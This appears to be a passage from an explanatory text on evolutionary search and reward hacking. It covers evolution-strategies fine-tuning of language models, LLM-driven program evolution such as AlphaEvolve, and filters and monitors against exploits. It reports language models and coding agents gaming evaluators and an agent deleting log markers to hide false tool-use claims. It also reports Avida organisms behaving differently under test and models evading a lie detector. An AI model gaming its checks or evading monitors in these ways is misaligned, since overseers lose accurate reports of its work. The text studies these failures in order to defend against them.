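MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found ways to force open the disabled gripper, combines a search for variety with an ordinary score. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who introduced it, divide the possible behaviours into a grid. Each cell keeps the best controller found so far with that kind of behaviour. The computer repeatedly picks a controller from the grid, mutates it, tests it, and works out which cell the new one belongs in. The new controller takes the cell if it is empty or its occupant scored lower, so a controller competes only against others that behave similarly.

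In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used the algorithm to build a large stock of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if a leg broke, the robot could try a few and find one that still worked. The score was walking speed. The descriptor was the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, rounded to one of five levels from 0 to 100 per cent. Six feet with five levels each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, and the algorithm filled about 13,000 of them. The physical robot could then usually find a working gait within two minutes of being damaged.

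One cell was for gaits in which none of the six feet ever touched the ground. The researchers had assumed it would stay empty, but Lehman and colleagues report that the algorithm filled it. A video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

The descriptor recorded contact by the feet, which the researchers had taken to mean any contact with the ground. The elbow gait exposed the difference, just as Sims's towers exposed the difference between speed and walking. But the elbow gait did much less harm, because it took one cell out of thousands and the faster conventional gaits kept theirs. It might even be useful to a robot with damaged feet. If Cully and his colleagues had selected on speed alone, they would probably never have seen it, because faster gaits would have displaced it.

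### Do objectives get in the way?

Lehman and Stanley conclude more broadly from these results that the steps leading to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, as the alien face didn't resemble a car. A score for such a goal measures resemblance to it, so selecting by that score discards these steps. The two researchers also found some support outside the maze. Simulated two-legged robots selected for novelty walked about 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for those selected for distance walked.

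Picbreeder is weaker evidence than the maze. Its visitors looked for pictures that seemed promising rather than selecting at random, and the car is a success chosen afterwards from a very large number of attempts. The maze, though, was designed to make straight-line distance a misleading score. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better score, but using it would have required knowing the route.

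Critics point out that the behaviour descriptor is itself a designed criterion. In the maze, the descriptor and the goal were both positions, so a search that covered every position had to reach the goal. If the descriptor had been average speed, novelty search would have found robots that drove at every speed, and there would be no reason to expect any of them to solve the maze. Steijn Kistemaker and Shimon Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tested how the choice of descriptor affects the results. In their account, a descriptor helps when the differences it records relate to how likely a controller's descendants are to succeed.

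The other main objection is that there may be too many behaviours to explore. If Cully's robot had twelve legs, the same five levels would give 244 million cells, and a search of 20 million tests could fill at most 8 per cent of them. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez argued for combining novelty with an ordinary fitness score on such problems. Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argued that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like sampling the descriptor's range evenly. This helps a great deal if successes make up a reasonable share of the range, but very little if they occupy only a tiny part of it.

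Novelty search can still work with a large number of descriptor values. Lehman and Stanley found that it solved the maze even when they recorded many positions along the robot's path instead of only the last. They also proposed minimal criteria, which are basic requirements an individual has to meet before its novelty counts. These keep the search away from useless behaviour but bring back part of the objective.

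Both sides have a good case. The maze shows that a plausible score can be worse than useless, and the open wall shows that novelty search depends on conditions the experimenter sets. Researchers who use novelty search still use an objective to decide whether a run has succeeded, but not to choose the parents.

Researchers working on open-ended evolution, which aims for systems that produce new things indefinitely, have recently tried to avoid writing descriptors by hand. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2024) searched for simulated worlds whose images differed according to a model trained on many pictures and captions. This criterion is closer to what a person would notice, but it depends on which differences the model detects. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024) include this dependence in their definition, calling a system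 open-ended for a particular observer if it keeps producing things that the observer finds novel and can learn from.

### What each rule of copying favours

Sims's falling towers did well under selection for average velocity, but in a world like Tierra, falling over would spread only if it helped a creature copy itself, for instance by bringing it to a neighbour it could exploit. Under mEDEA, a tower's single fall might bring it within radio range of a few others, but a creature that kept moving would meet more and leave more copies.

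Novelty search might not get rid of the towers. If the descriptor were the finishing position, the first tower to land five metres away would score well, but exact copies of it would not. A slightly taller tower would land somewhere new, so towers could keep growing for as long as the simulator allowed. Under MAP-Elites with a grid based on body height, towers would occupy the cells for tall bodies, and short creatures that walked could survive in the cells for short bodies even if they were slower. The experimenter would still have to watch the creatures in each cell to find out which could walk.

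## Evolving large networks, language models and programs

The controllers in the foraging experiments had about 30 weights, and even the networks that played Atari games had fewer than two million. Researchers have since applied the same loop to language models, which are neural networks with billions of weights that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They have also evolved programs by using language models to rewrite each parent into its offspring, instead of making random changes.

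Mutation in the foraging experiment flipped two or three bits of a genome. Algorithms for large networks usually add a little noise to every weight instead, so a behaviour can spread only if it persists when all the weights change slightly.

### Three algorithms for large networks

In 2017, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm without crossover to train networks of about four million weights to play Atari games. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring networks as parents. Each offspring is a copy of one parent with noise added:

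$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the parent's weights, $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutation. The best network also passes unchanged into the next generation. A random number generator always produces the same noise from the same starting number, or seed, so the computer can store seeds instead of weights. After 100 generations, 101 seeds are enough to rebuild a network of four million weights.

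Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in the same year, combines selection with ordinary gradient learning. Several networks train in parallel with different settings, such as the size of each learning step. From time to time, the algorithm replaces a weak network with a copy of a stronger one, slightly changes the copied settings, and continues training. The copy inherits what the stronger network has learned, whereas the offspring of a foraging robot inherited only the weights its parent started with. If one network learns to exploit a flaw in the score, copying can spread the exploit to the others.

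Evolution strategies, in the form that Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied to deep networks in 2017, keep only one network from round to round. In each round, the computer makes $N$ noisy copies, scores them, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n, \qquad Z_n = \frac{R_n - \bar R}{s_R}$$

Here $R_n$ is the score of the copy with noise $\varepsilon_n$, $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that round, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If two copies score 1 and 3, $Z$ is −1 for the worse copy and +1 for the better one, so the network moves away from the worse copy's noise and towards the better copy's. The computer then discards both copies.

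A genetic algorithm copies winners, but this update averages over all the copies. Its target is the expected score of a noisy copy, not the score of the network itself:

$$J(\theta) = \operatorname{E}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Suppose an exploit scores 1, but only 30 per cent of its noisy copies keep it and the rest score 0. Its average is 0.3. An intended behaviour that scores 0.6 in every copy averages 0.6, so a search that maximises the average score of noisy copies would favour it over the exploit. Such a search selects directly for mutational robustness. A genetic algorithm that protects its best individual would keep the exploit.

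These early studies found that evolution strategies could match reinforcement learning in games and control tasks, but they used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Researchers generally assumed that a network with billions of weights would need far too many copies.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a population of only 30 to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. The figures here come from the first version of the paper, from September 2025, which the researchers later revised.

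They compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In both, the model generates answers with some randomness, and gradient steps make the tokens of better-scoring answers more likely. PPO usually uses a second network to estimate the score to expect, while GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. For GRPO, it shows the better of two versions.

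| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

#### The conciseness test

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. Their evidence comes from training the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. For each question they had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". The reward was

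$$R = -\,|\text{length of the answer} - \text{length of the shortest correct answer}|$$

It measured only length, so any three characters would have earned full marks for the question about colours. (The formula gives zero at best, so the positive averages below must be on a different scale.)

The researchers also measured the KL divergence, which is how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. GRPO can include a penalty on this divergence, with strength $\beta$. Evolution strategies had no such penalty. They ran each setting four times, and the averages leave out models that hacked the reward.

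| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 | 0.861 | Observed |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 | 1.354 | Observed |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategies, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

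With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without the penalty.

This is a small test, with one model and one reward. None of the eight evolution strategies runs in the table hacked the reward, but the true rate of hacking could still be as high as about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Qiu and colleagues do not say how many of the GRPO runs hacked the reward.

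### Is a distribution of solutions harder to game?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. Reinforcement learning improves a single solution, while evolution strategies improve a distribution of solutions around the current network. A solution that hacks the reward usually has low-scoring neighbours, they argue, so it raises the average score only slightly.

They also suggest a second explanation. Reinforcement learning explores by picking tokens at random, so the model eventually picks a nonsense symbol, gets a high reward and becomes more likely to pick that symbol again. In their evolution strategies runs, each copy always chose its most likely token, so a rare symbol could not appear by chance. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the methods differed in both respects.

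The argument about distributions applies only to fragile exploits. If 90 per cent of noisy copies had kept the exploit in the example above, its average would have been 0.9 and it would have beaten the honest behaviour. Many unintended strategies are robust. The light-seeking robots evolved to spin, an unexpected solution, partly because spinning survived mutation so well. Evolution strategies also produced the network that scored nearly a million points by exploiting a bug in Q\*bert. For language models, researchers could test the argument directly by adding noise to a model that already games its reward and counting how many copies still do so. None of the studies described here did this.

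#### Later replications

Later comparisons have been less favourable to evolution strategies. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code with a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 or 4 percentage points.

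Both studies trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown. GRPO scored 14.8 per cent in the first study and 56.4 per cent in the second, while evolution strategies scored 37.3 and 53.0. The much larger change in the GRPO score suggests that the original advantage of evolution strategies came largely from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues mention implementation, settings and evaluation as possible reasons for the difference. The original comparison of reward hacking may have the same weakness, since it also depends on how well the researchers ran GRPO.

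Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies also damaged skills the model already had. Countdown scores stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO instead.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer an explanation based on random drift. If a weight has no effect on the score, the noise added to it is unrelated to $Z_n$, yet the update still moves it. Each round adds a random step with variance $\alpha^2/N$. After $T$ rounds, a network with $d$ such weights will have moved by a squared distance of about

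$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each, with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$. If every weight is treated as irrelevant, the formula predicts that the weights will have moved a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all of the movement was drift. GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving the weights only 1.0 and 1.8.

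Drift can damage abilities that the current task does not test, much as the predators in the pursuit experiment lost the ability to avoid walls. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

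The same experiment weakens another part of the original claim. Qiu and colleagues had taken a low KL divergence as a sign that training preserved the model's behaviour. Hoy and colleagues also found a slightly lower divergence for evolution strategies on the first task, but in later training, evolution strategies changed the model's answers on the other tasks more than GRPO did. The change on other tasks averaged 0.53 times the change on the task being trained for evolution strategies and 0.23 times for GRPO, although the ratio varied greatly among the three runs. Neither replication reports a test of reward hacking, so the claim about reward hacking still rests mainly on the conciseness experiment.

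### Programs rewritten by a language model

Instead of evolving a language model's weights, researchers can leave the model unchanged and use it to mutate programs. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe how people use it. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

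1. It chooses a parent from a population of earlier programs, with a preference for high scores.
2. It gives the parent and the problem description to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. It runs the new program and scores it with the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.
4. It adds the program to the population, where it can become a parent in turn.

A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long.

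Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to fill grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible. The rule was that no three rows and three columns could have ones at all nine places where they cross. Each program produced two grids. The first grid's score was the number of ones it contained, doubled if it matched the record and quadrupled if it beat it, or −1 if it broke the rule. The second received a small score for breaking the rule less often than expected, so that programs that had not yet succeeded could still be rewarded for progress.

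The search settled the exact maximum for three grid sizes and gave lower bounds for 41 more, for roughly 15 to 30 dollars per size. Seven of the evolved programs reached a best possible grid, and two of these did little more than print a finished grid. Printing the grid is a valid answer to the mathematical question, because anybody can check it, but a user who wanted a general construction method would have regarded it as gaming the task.

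#### How a language model changes mutation

A random mutation does not depend on how the evaluation function works. If an exploit needs three changes, random mutation will hardly ever produce them together, as with the gait that could have beaten the toppling tower, so the population usually has to reach the exploit through intermediate programs that score well enough to survive. A language model can make all three changes in a single rewrite, because it writes them as parts of one piece of code.

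A language model can also use the evaluation function as information. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a version of their search in which the prompt contained little besides the evaluation code and the format of the required function. A model with that prompt could notice a missing check and write a program to exploit it, even if no earlier program had done so by chance. After observing reward hacking in their experiments, they had to add checks on the types and values of the programs' outputs.

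The same ability can reduce gaming, since users can tell a language model what to avoid. Bhan and colleagues, for example, discouraged rewrites that turned a construction method into pure random search. Language models also tend to write conventional code, so they may be less likely to find exploits as strange as those in Sims's swimming creatures. None of these studies measures how much more often a model proposes exploits when it can see the evaluation code.

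#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents (programs that use a language model to write and edit software). The system takes an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own source code, and tests the new version on programming problems before adding it to the archive.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as a program that runs tests. They detected these claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the underlying problem. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking.

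The program that deleted the files of correct answers had similarly interfered with its evaluation, but the deletion raised every program's score equally. An agent that removes the markers from its own logs raises only its own score and those of its descendants, so selection can favour this behaviour.

### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

Bäuerle and colleagues, several of whom helped build AlphaEvolve, followed 11 mathematicians who used it for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user reported a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Other programs returned an unexpected kind of object that made the evaluation function wrongly give a high score. One participant often thought an experiment was going well when "it was cheating".

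Before a run, a second language model checked the user's set-up for flaws the developers had seen before. Users found this helpful, but new exploits were still common during runs. Many users ran a short experiment, watched it, corrected the evaluation function and started again.

The mathematicians also had the bootstrap problem. One wanted a small set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) that together sliced every edge of a figure. Counting only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. Partial credit would have helped, but the mathematician warned that a set slicing 99 per cent of the edges might look very different from one slicing them all. The developers suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

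The study is good evidence that gaming is common enough to shape how people work with such systems. Bäuerle and colleagues do not count how many of the 2,300 experiments produced an exploit, so the study does not give a rate.

### How much selection contributes

A language model can often write a good program without any evolution, so a high final score does not show that selection produced it. The simplest control is to sample many programs from the model independently, so that none descends from another, and keep the best.

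Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine mathematical problems and a budget of 20 dollars per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second control showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This control kept inheritance but removed selection for high scores, like the version of the maze experiment that chose parents at random. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of these comparisons.

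How people formulated a problem affected the results more than which search method they used. On one problem where lower values are better, all three methods reached 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three reached 0.3482.

#### Comparisons at equal cost

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that rewriting a program uses nearly six times as many tokens on average as writing a new one, because the model has to read the parent and often other earlier programs too. Studies that give both methods the same number of attempts therefore give evolution a much larger token budget.

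One study compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, with 40 runs for each of the 15 combinations of system and task. At equal cost, and with known exploits removed, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 12 combinations, one of which was indistinguishable from a tie. It led by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle. On that task, a good program can be improved through a long series of edits. Evolution's advantage is probably greater at larger budgets, because its scores were still rising when those of independent sampling had nearly levelled off.

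Beck and colleagues' Hill Sampling is a very simple form of selection. The model generates 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, the best edited version replaces that program if it is at least as good, and the process repeats. Even without a population, crossover or any way of preserving variety, Hill Sampling did better than independent sampling on two of three mathematical problems and about the same on the third. On circle packing, where the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius, it narrowly beat the best published result in under five hours.

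They also applied evolution strategies to the weights of the language models that wrote the programs. This raised the programs' average score, but the best program was worse than the best one they got with the learning rate set to zero, where the models received random noise and never learned. Sampling from the unmodified model was better still. An update that improves the average can make rare, outstanding programs less likely.

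#### Selection can multiply an exploit

One task in the equal-cost study was to schedule 300 database transactions as quickly as possible. The best evolved program appeared to be five times as good as independent sampling, but it scheduled only three of the transactions, and the evaluation function did not check for missing ones. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, the advantage shrank from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

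In the worst-affected run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the same score. Independent sampling can also produce a program that uses the exploit, but later samples do not inherit it.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found the extreme form of the exploit in only two of 40 runs of the AdaEvolve system. Many studies make only one run, and some up to three. Three runs drawn from those 40 would have had about a 15 per cent chance of including one with the extreme form. Another system's best program used a milder version that left out about 45 of 100 transactions in one of its three workloads. Its score was only moderately higher than that of a legitimate program, so it would have been easy to mistake for real progress.

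### Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

Gradient-based reinforcement learning can also turn a flaw in a checker into a model's main behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines training in which a program checks the model's answers. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO raised the share of answers that the checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs followed this pattern. The model was already exploiting the checker before GRPO began, so the experiment shows how reinforcement learning spreads an exploit but not how it first finds one. The experiment did not include a comparison with evolution.

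Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compare reinforcement learning and evolutionary search more directly. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and rewarded a language model for good outcomes under the old rules. The prompts did not ask for loopholes. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the known loopholes, compared with 53.44 per cent for an evolutionary search with the same number of attempts.

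Independent sampling found 53.75 per cent, so evolution added nothing to the total, but it did find loopholes sooner. On average, the first strategy evolution found for a regulation covered 43.44 per cent of that regulation's known loopholes, against 33.75 per cent for independent sampling.

This result agrees with the conciseness test, but it involves a different kind of evolution. In Liu and colleagues' study, the evolutionary search combined and rewrote candidate strategies without changing the model's weights, whereas reinforcement learning changed them. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether evolution strategies would game a reward less than GRPO when both train the model. Another language model simulated the outcomes, so the results may depend partly on its judgements.

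The evidence does not show whether evolution or reinforcement learning leads to more gaming of the criterion in general. The conciseness test favours evolution strategies, but it covers only one reward, and the replications cast doubt on the strength of the GRPO baseline in the same study. AlphaEvolve's users often encountered gaming, but nobody gave the same flawed evaluation functions to a reinforcement learning system.

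Whether a method reports an average or a single best result may matter as much as whether it uses gradients. Suppose a language model writes an exploit once in 2,000 attempts. A search of 8,000 programs has about a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one, and will return it as the winner if it has the highest score. In a method that trains the model on its average score, the exploit affects only 0.05 per cent of attempts at first, although training can make it more common.

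## Finding and removing unintended strategies

To remove an unintended strategy, experimenters usually watch the best individuals, work out how their behaviour earns a high score, change the scoring or the test conditions so that it no longer does, and run evolution again. Sims and Krčah fixed their scoring this way, and Krčah needed more than one round.

Restarting from new random genomes is generally safer than continuing with the old population. By the time an experimenter notices an exploit, its lineage may have displaced all the others, as the toppling towers displaced the walkers. Under a new score that ignored falling, walkers would then have had to evolve from towers. An experimenter who saves earlier populations can also go back to one that still contains other lineages.

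The same cycle appears in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The KV cache is the memory where a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. The researchers evolved programs that choose which entries to keep when space is short. Their evaluation code did not check that a program kept the permitted number of entries, and evolution produced a program that exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and repeated the test. They found a second exploit at iteration 1,264 of one search, so they discarded that program and reported the one from iteration 1,073. Because they had only one run, they could not tell whether the earlier program's success was repeatable or came from a lucky lineage.

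Experimenters can close some loopholes before the search begins. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a language model rewrote programs to make them train a small neural network as quickly as possible. At the start of each test, the system overwrote the program's settings for the training data, the validation data and the length of the text samples, and substituted its own calculation of the error. A program could still change any of these, but the changes did not affect its score. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that bypassed a memory limit by intercepting the resulting error message and continuing to run. The paper recommends restricting which parts of the code the language model can edit.

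These protections remove the benefit of an exploit, so nobody has to recognise it. Inspecting individuals and deleting those that use one is riskier, because any that are missed keep their advantage and can reproduce.

### Ofria's test in Avida

Charles Ofria ran into this problem in Avida, the world of self-copying programs, while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. That research led to the idea of survival of the flattest. He wanted to study only robustness to mutation, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving.

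According to Lehman and colleagues, his system paused at every mutation and tested the new organism away from the population to see how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others.

Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test because they did not replicate faster than their parents there. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated at full speed.

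Stopping during the test probably gave an organism no advantage at first, since one that was no faster than its parent would have passed anyway. But it let the organism's descendants pass even if a later mutation made them faster, while other lineages lost every such mutation. Selection only had to favour lineages that stopped on those particular numbers, so the organisms did not need to know that they were being tested.

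Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Certain tasks sped up an organism's replication, and organisms had evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster in the main population.

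A simple model shows why performing a task only some of the time worked. Suppose that an organism performs a task with probability $p$ and that its gain in speed is proportional to $p$. It passes one test with probability $1-p$. A new beneficial mutation survives its first few generations with a probability roughly proportional to its advantage, so the chance of founding a successful lineage is proportional to

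$$p(1-p)$$

which is highest when $p$ is one half. If every mutant had to pass $n$ tests, the expression would be $p(1-p)^n$, with its peak at $p = 1/(n+1)$. Ten tests would lower the peak from 0.25 to 0.035, but an organism that performed the task one time in 11 would still pass all ten tests 39 per cent of the time. More tests would slow the improvement without stopping it.

The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. It probably succeeded because it did not depend on a single test at the moment of mutation. Any organism that gained from a task in the main population could also be removed there.

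### How much a filter has to catch

A filter can fail even if no organism evolves to evade it. Consider the selection rule from the foraging experiment, in which each parent leaves five copies on average. Suppose that a filter inspects every copy before the computer chooses parents, and catches each copy that carries an exploit with probability $c$. If a fraction $q$ of copies keep the exploit, its lineage changes in size each generation by a factor of

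$$g = 5q(1-c)$$

and it shrinks only if $c > 1 - 1/(5q)$.

If every copy keeps the exploit, $q$ is 1 and the filter must catch more than 80 per cent of copies for the lineage to shrink. At exactly 80 per cent, the lineage stays the same size on average, and at 90 per cent it halves each generation. If the filter catches only half, the lineage grows 2.5-fold per generation, so a single parent's descendants could fill all 200 parental places in about six generations. If only 60 per cent of copies keep the exploit, the filter needs to catch just over two-thirds of those, because mutation removes the exploit from the other 40 per cent.

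The calculation assumes that the filter has the same, independent chance of catching each copy. It also assumes that uncaught copies always rank high enough to become parents, that there is room for them, and that the exploit does not arise in any other lineage. If the exploit is easy to find, even a good filter will have to keep removing new cases.

Equal detection is the least realistic assumption, because offspring resemble their parents. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 individuals carry an exploit that the filter catches 95 per cent of the time, and that each survivor leaves an average of five offspring. The carriers' lineage shrinks to a quarter of its size each generation and produces about 270 carriers in all, including the original 200. Suppose also that one carrier in 100 has a heritable change that lowers its chance of being caught to 50 per cent. If the number of offspring varies randomly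 around the average, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one such variant founds a lasting lineage, which then grows 2.5-fold per generation. If that happens, the variant will soon make up most of the remaining exploits, even though the filter caught 95 per cent of the original ones.

### A test that never affects selection

If experimenters run a test only on the finished result, evolution cannot favour genomes that evade it, because passing does not lead to more copies. A final test can still miss an exploit, and it comes too late to stop one from taking over the population. Combining it with a filter during evolution gives some protection against both problems.

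Experimenters can also turn a final test into a form of selection by repeating it on many runs. Suppose the test misses one exploit in ten, and 20 separate runs all end in exploits. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes, and an experimenter who reports only that run will have selected an exploit that evades the test. This selection is weaker than a filter inside the loop because the runs do not inherit from one another, but it becomes stronger if the experimenter uses the controller that passed to start the next run.

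*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety tests inside such a loop favour variants that look safe during testing, and that evasion only has to work on the inputs the tests use, whereas a reliable test has to work for every input. Ofria's first test failed in this way. The same problem can occur without evolution. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when Cundy and Gleave trained language models against a lie detector, the models came to evade it in some settings.

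*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping the evaluators that choose updates separate from the references used to assess safety. If the evaluators change, researchers can save earlier versions of the system and score them with both the old and new evaluators. If a saved version scores higher with the new evaluator, the new evaluator is more lenient, since the version has not changed.

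### Inspection by a second agent

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measured the effect of using a language model as the filter. In the paper's system, Vesper, a coding agent rewrites a parent program and the evaluation code scores the result. A second agent then reads the new program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Flagged programs cannot become parents.

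They tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, using two OpenAI models to write the programs. The smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, always did the inspecting. In some runs, the coding agent could also search a database of earlier attempts. Each condition had two runs, each with a budget of 40 million tokens. The table gives the average number of programs, the average share flagged, and the best score from either run.

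| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs per run, with inspection | Flagged as exploits | Best score with inspection | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.631 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.612 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.627 | 2.636 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from two models and one task that more capable models exploit the evaluation more often. In the runs without inspection, GPT-5.2-Codex produced scores above 10 billion, while the smaller model's highest score was a plausible 2.636. This supports the conclusion for these two models, and it shows that the difference between them does not come only from how the inspecting agent judged the programs.

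By contrast, *Frontis-MA1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to build machine-learning systems, and observed exploits particularly in the smaller models. One model randomly shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it. Both results could be right if weak models exploit the score because they cannot do the task, while strong models find exploits that weak ones miss. The researchers added a language model that inspected the code before it ran, and gave flagged programs a reward of −0.5.

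Vesper's inspection did not clearly improve the final result. Ishibashi and colleagues say that it helped GPT-5.2-Codex, but in their table the best score with inspection is equal or lower. For the runs without inspection, they simply discarded any score above 3 before reporting the best. Geometry justifies that cut-off. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so their radii $r_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

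The cut-off applied only to reported results, so exploits could become parents during the search. The search still found a program that scored 2.636, perhaps before the exploits spread. Vesper also divides its population into five groups that exchange programs only occasionally, which would slow that spread.

A cut-off works only if the experimenter knows what scores are possible, and it cannot catch an exploit with a plausible score, such as the program that left out 45 of 100 transactions. Inspecting the code might catch such an exploit, but Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many exploits their second agent missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged. It is therefore unclear whether the agent caught enough exploits to make a lineage of them shrink.

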